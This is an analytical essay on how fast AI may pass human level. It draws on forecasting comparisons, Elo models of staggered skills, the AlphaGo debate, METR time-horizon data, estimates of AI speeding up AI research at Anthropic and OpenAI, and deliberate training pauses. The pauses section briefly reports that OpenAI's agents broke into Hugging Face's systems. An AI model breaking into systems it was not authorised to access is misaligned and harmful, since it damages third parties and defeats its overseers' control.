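There are signs that AI forecasters can still improve and that the best possible score can still fall. *Tetlock Among the Machines* notes that AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can read, and that they sometimes misapply probability or are too confident. Developers can fix at least the first of these problems. The same article describes an agent that interpreted election results in Amharic for one question and, for another, followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. Such agents can gather information that most human forecasters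 would never have time to find, which lowers the best possible score just as the obscure document did.

People and AI can also share an avoidable mistake. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. One surprise proves little, and some experts attribute all the underestimates to a single error that affected many related questions. But if forecasts are wrong in the same direction year after year, a better forecaster could correct them.

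The comparison also covers only questions that resolve within months. Alexander says researchers still believe that superforecasters are better at conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are also still better at forecasting years ahead, though nobody has tested this rigorously. These may be the forecasts that governments need most, and also the ones where the best possible forecast improves least on an ordinary newspaper reader's.

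### What a small lead is worth

Even a small improvement over the best people can be very profitable. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 65 cents that pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 70%. Forecasting the true chance gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.2125 for the market price. That difference is barely visible on a leaderboard, but each dollar spent on such contracts returns about $1.08 on average.

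The gain compounds if the forecaster can repeat the bet. Her money grows fastest in the long run if she stakes about 14% of it each time. After 100 independent bets like this, she would typically have 1.76 times her original money, and after 1,000, about 280 times, ignoring fees and the effect of her bets on the price.

AI forecasting companies report profits of this kind. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% in about three months, and a developer at its rival Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, according to Hindustan Times. At the edge in the example, the second gain would take roughly 1,900 bets in a row, so the developer probably had larger edges or a lot of luck. News coverage also leaves out people who tried the same thing and lost their $35.

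Speed and price matter even when accuracy is equal. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A company could get a forecast for every decision it makes instead of only the largest ones. Likewise, a 1.5-point lead in persuasion after several months is small for one conversation, but an AI system can hold millions of conversations at once.

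In a market, though, profit depends on being better than the other traders rather than better than people in general. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. Once many traders use equally good systems, the price in the example should move from 65 cents towards 70, and the profit will disappear even though each system forecasts better than people do.

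## Whether the argument carries over from single tasks to general ability

Forecasting, persuasion and Go each test one kind of skill, but the argument about AI passing human level is usually about a system that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Such a system may pass people at different tasks in different years, which would make the overall transition slower than the transition at any single task. It may also become good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement just as it nears human level.

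### Ten tasks, one a year

Suppose general ability consists of ten tasks, and an AI system starts 1,000 Elo points behind the best expert at each of them. In the first year it gains 2,000 points at the first task and nothing at the others. In the second year it does the same at the second task, and so on. At each task, it is in the near-even range for 400/2,000 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. But its average position relative to the experts across the ten tasks improves by only 200 points a year, so the average is in that range for 400/200 = 2 years.

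| | One task a year | All ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Near even at each task | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Near even on average | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| From 1,000 points behind to 1,000 ahead, on average | 10 years | 1 year |

After five years, the system wins 99.7% of contests at five tasks and loses 99.7% at the other five, so it is exactly level with the experts on average without being close to them at any task. A match at any one task should be lopsided, as Yudkowsky expected in Seoul, but a contest over all ten should end 5–5. Grace's averaging argument from 2015 therefore still works when AI crosses the human range quickly at each task.

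When a job requires all ten tasks, the chance that the system beats the experts at every one stays below 1% for nine years and then rises to 97% in the tenth year. An employer would see a sudden jump, even though the system's average improved by the same 200 points every year.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence of how much real tasks differ in difficulty. It estimates how often the company's coding agents complete tasks in its own research without human help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If we treat each task as an opponent, as with the ARC puzzles, the easiest and hardest of these are about 420 Elo points apart.

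In the same figures, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Those are gains of 182 and 223 Elo points in seven months, or 26 to 32 a month. At that pace, an agent needs 13 to 15 months to go from succeeding at a quarter of such tasks to succeeding at three quarters, and its weakest kind of work is 13 to 16 months behind its strongest. Getting through the whole set would take a little over two years. Staggering makes the passage about twice as long here, compared with ten times as long in the example.

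This estimate is rough. Monitoring tasks may be shorter than coding tasks, and an agent that succeeds at half of the tasks doesn't match a researcher who can do nearly all of them. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If staff now hand over harder tasks, the agents have improved faster than the rates suggest. Research at one AI company is far less varied than law, management and medicine together, so tasks across the whole economy are probably further apart.

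Nobody has a complete list of the tasks that general ability requires. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the time of the language model GPT-4, compares general AI to self-driving cars, whose makers discovered new problems only after solving earlier ones. They couldn't learn how a car handles debris until it could stay in its lane, and a car has to drive many miles before it encounters a fire crew. If AI developers keep finding skills missing from their list, human level will keep turning out to be further away than they thought. The essay's examples are out of date. It described language models as good at exercises that take a person a few minutes, and they now finish some that take many hours. But its general point would explain why a system can pass many tests and still be unable to replace an employee.

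### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about which earlier technology general AI would resemble, and they kept returning to AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo should have surprised people who expect smooth progress. Christiano disagreed and tried to show how far AlphaGo was from the existing trend.

According to Christiano, Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year since 1980, and the best were strong amateurs in 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the 2012 programs, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to more computing power during play. The other three or four stones took about as many years, so programs reached professional level roughly when the earlier trend implied they would. Yamashita's 2011 forecast supports this conclusion.

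Later versions of DeepMind's program were far ahead of the trend. Christiano first estimated their lead at about six years after allowing for computing power, then recalculated in Elo points. Programs had been gaining around 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best version was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or a lead of 11 years. Some of the gain came from better hardware, and games between versions of the same program exaggerate the gaps. He still estimated a lead of about ten years, and agreed that this was a lot more than the five he had granted at first.

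Going from a good amateur to the best professionals in four years seemed enormous to Yudkowsky. He suspected that somebody had chosen handicap stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the leap look small. Christiano replied that the graph showing the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

Christiano attributed the rest to DeepMind's investment in a neglected game. This seems right, but the jump would still have surprised a forecaster who didn't foresee that investment. If she had extended the old trend in 2014, she would have predicted roughly when programs would reach the level of the best humans, but her forecast of how far they would surpass it would have been about ten years late.

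Some readers of Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, thought both men could be right, because progress was probably gradual inside DeepMind but looked sudden to everyone else. One reader added that AlphaGo's main components had all appeared in public papers years earlier, and that the achievement was combining them well. If the components of general AI also already exist separately, the public might see little progress until one company combines them.

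The two men expected general AI to develop very differently. Christiano thought it would develop like computers, aeroplanes and solar panels. As a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it, and they find the easy improvements before any one group can make a huge leap. He expected AI to get steadily better at AI research, with a long period of being mediocre at it. He conceded that if AI got better at improving AI the way DeepMind's programs had got better at Go, progress would be extremely fast.

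Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it crossed some threshold, and then to have an overwhelming one. He said that having 95% of the technology for a self-replicating organism doesn't give you 95% of the impact, and he thought a self-driving car that copes with 99% of situations is almost worthless. The employer in the ten-task example likewise sees little value in nine skills out of ten. Christiano thought the language models of 2021 had few uses simply because they were still dumb.

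Developments since then fit Christiano's description of an industry better than Yudkowsky's view. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and agents complete about half of a researcher's shorter tasks, which is the mediocre stage Christiano predicted. But Yudkowsky denied only that we could learn much from such a stage about what comes after it. Christiano complained that this left Yudkowsky with few predictions anyone could check in advance.

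### Task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure progress across many tasks on a single scale. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. This length is the model's time horizon. The scale doesn't stop at human ability, because a task could take a person a decade or a large team a century.

The time horizon scale also has no point that corresponds to the best human. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, so it does not yet match that person on them. On tasks of a few minutes, it may be more reliable than the person and much faster. The horizon can therefore be used to measure how fast AI is improving, but not to determine when it passes people.

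In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that AI models would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest on record was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, released only two and a half months after it. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of hard tasks. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks.

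Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) requires 11 doublings of task length. That would take 3.7 years at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, or about six years at the 2019 to 2025 pace of a little under two doublings a year. Either would be fast by the standard of chess, if the doublings continued and each were equally hard.

Tenfold increases in task length probably aren't all equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Another reanalysis, *Robustness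 check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), gives more reason to trust the estimated pace of progress. Uncertainty about how long people take could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out a more basic problem that no reanalysis can fix. Nobody has a scale on which each unit is the same increase in ability, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Without one, it is unclear what "AI is improving exponentially" means. Claims about dates are safer, because the time between two fixed landmarks, such as the time spent in the near-even range, doesn't depend on the scale.

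In November 2026, METR released new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states both findings in its title. Progress on some tasks is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can't check either kind of work, so one would expect AI to get good at these tasks later than others.

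Horizons are also much shorter outside the test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside two AI companies to estimate how long a task agents can complete with 80% reliability instead of 50%. He finds about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. A 33-fold gap would close in five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace, if real work improves as quickly as test scores do. Naam argues that it doesn't, because the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. The changing mix of tasks makes this hard to judge, but his figures are good evidence that a long horizon on tidy tests doesn't yet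 mean agents can reliably do real tasks of that length.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Feedback raises the rate of progress in the formula for the near-even range. Suppose again that the average gap closes by 200 points a year, so that AI would spend two years near even. If AI begins to help with research as it enters that range, and the rate doubles smoothly with every 400 points gained, the first 400 points take about 1.4 years, the next 400 take 0.7 years and the next 400 take under 0.4 years. In this model, feedback shortens the time near human level by only about a quarter. Its main effect comes later, when the system gains 400 points in a few months instead of two years.

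The model can't hold for long, because it implies infinite skill after 2.9 years. Research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each 400-point gain took twice as much research as the one before, the added difficulty would exactly cancel the feedback, and the rate would stay at 200 points a year.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether feedback would outweigh diminishing returns. It considers AI that can do every part of AI research but runs on a fixed stock of computers, so progress can come only from better software. Each efficiency improvement would let the same computers run more artificial researchers. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models has doubled about every six months.

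Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers, and that the first doubling takes six months. If each further doubling is one and a half times as hard as the last, the second takes 4.5 months, the third takes 3.4, and progress accelerates. If each is three times as hard, the second takes nine months and progress slows down. Forethought compares the past growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it, and concludes that progress would probably accelerate. Even then, it could be held back by the computing power needed for experiments and the months it can take to train a new model. Forethought thinks that more efficient experiments and shorter training runs could get around both obstacles, which is plausible but untested.

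No company has automated all of its research, and partial automation brings a much smaller speed-up than full automation would. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Suppose AI speeds up half of a project twelvefold but doesn't speed up the other half, which consists of waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. The tasks that AI learns late therefore slow the feedback from better AI to faster AI research, as well as the rise in AI's average ability.

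When OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this answer implies that a team with agents produces about 1.7 times as much as the same team without them.

### Has the feedback begun?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues likewise judged in September that the feedback was "not currently strong enough".

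Two months later METR came to a different conclusion about the pace, after its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. This index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

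METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

Unreleased models account for some of the difference between September and November. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models could still think the rate had stayed the same apart from one step up. Outsiders saw AlphaGo in a similar way, but this time the private record shows more acceleration than the public one.

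There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the doubling. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody else can check the reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a minor website, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from every developer. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who find that higher spending on research explains much of the acceleration.

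OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. On its internal version of the index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's estimate. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, and the two periods overlap.

The exact figure matters partly because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that in August the company didn't think it had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted many of METR's conclusions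 but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Doubling the rate of progress halves the time AI spends near human level. That is a modest change compared with the almost thirtyfold difference between AlphaGo and the chess programs. It would take repeated doublings to shorten a slow passage to a matter of months. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but it isn't confident of this and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

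### Forecasts of years and of decades

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In it, by late 2026 AI completes software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it completes tasks that take them over a year. Soon afterwards, automated research makes AI far more capable than people. The group has since revised its dates. More recently, Benjamin Todd, founder of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates Anthropic's figures on automation and finds it plausible that AI will do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.

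The Forecasting Research Institute's panels expect a much longer wait. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Someone who believed that AI gets stuck at human level would not give AGI an 80% chance, so most of these experts seem to accept that nothing special stops AI there. The two groups disagree about the premise that progress is fast, and in particular about whether fast progress in software and AI research will spread to everything else. This matters more under the institute's definition because, as with the employer who needs all ten tasks, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A person could expect AI to automate most AI research by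 2028 and still give a date in the 2040s for the last occupation, if she doubts that automated researchers would quickly extend AI to the remaining occupations.

The record of past forecasts doesn't clearly favour either group. Cotra's prediction for the end of 2026 looked too cautious within weeks, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. But Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that agents can do reliably. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI does on tests and overestimate how well it does at work, and a forecast of when AI will reach general ability depends on both.

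### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also delay the passage on purpose. If a company stops training while its system is near even with people, then:

time in near-even range = 400 Elo points / rate of progress + length of pause

A pause is not evidence of a limit on ability, though it could look like a plateau to outsiders, as could the end of the AlphaStar project.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September it stopped other training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

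These pauses have been short compared with the trends. At Epoch's 14 points a year, a complete stop of two weeks would reduce progress by about half a point. By November OpenAI's researchers were describing how they had built GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving one release delayed public access more than it delayed development. Some researchers also moved to safety work, which may slow progress in other areas. A longer pause would matter more, though it might delay progress by less than its full length. If developers keep buying chips and collecting ideas during the pause, they could make up part of the lost time once training resumes, and AI would then pass through the rest of the human range faster than it had before the pause.
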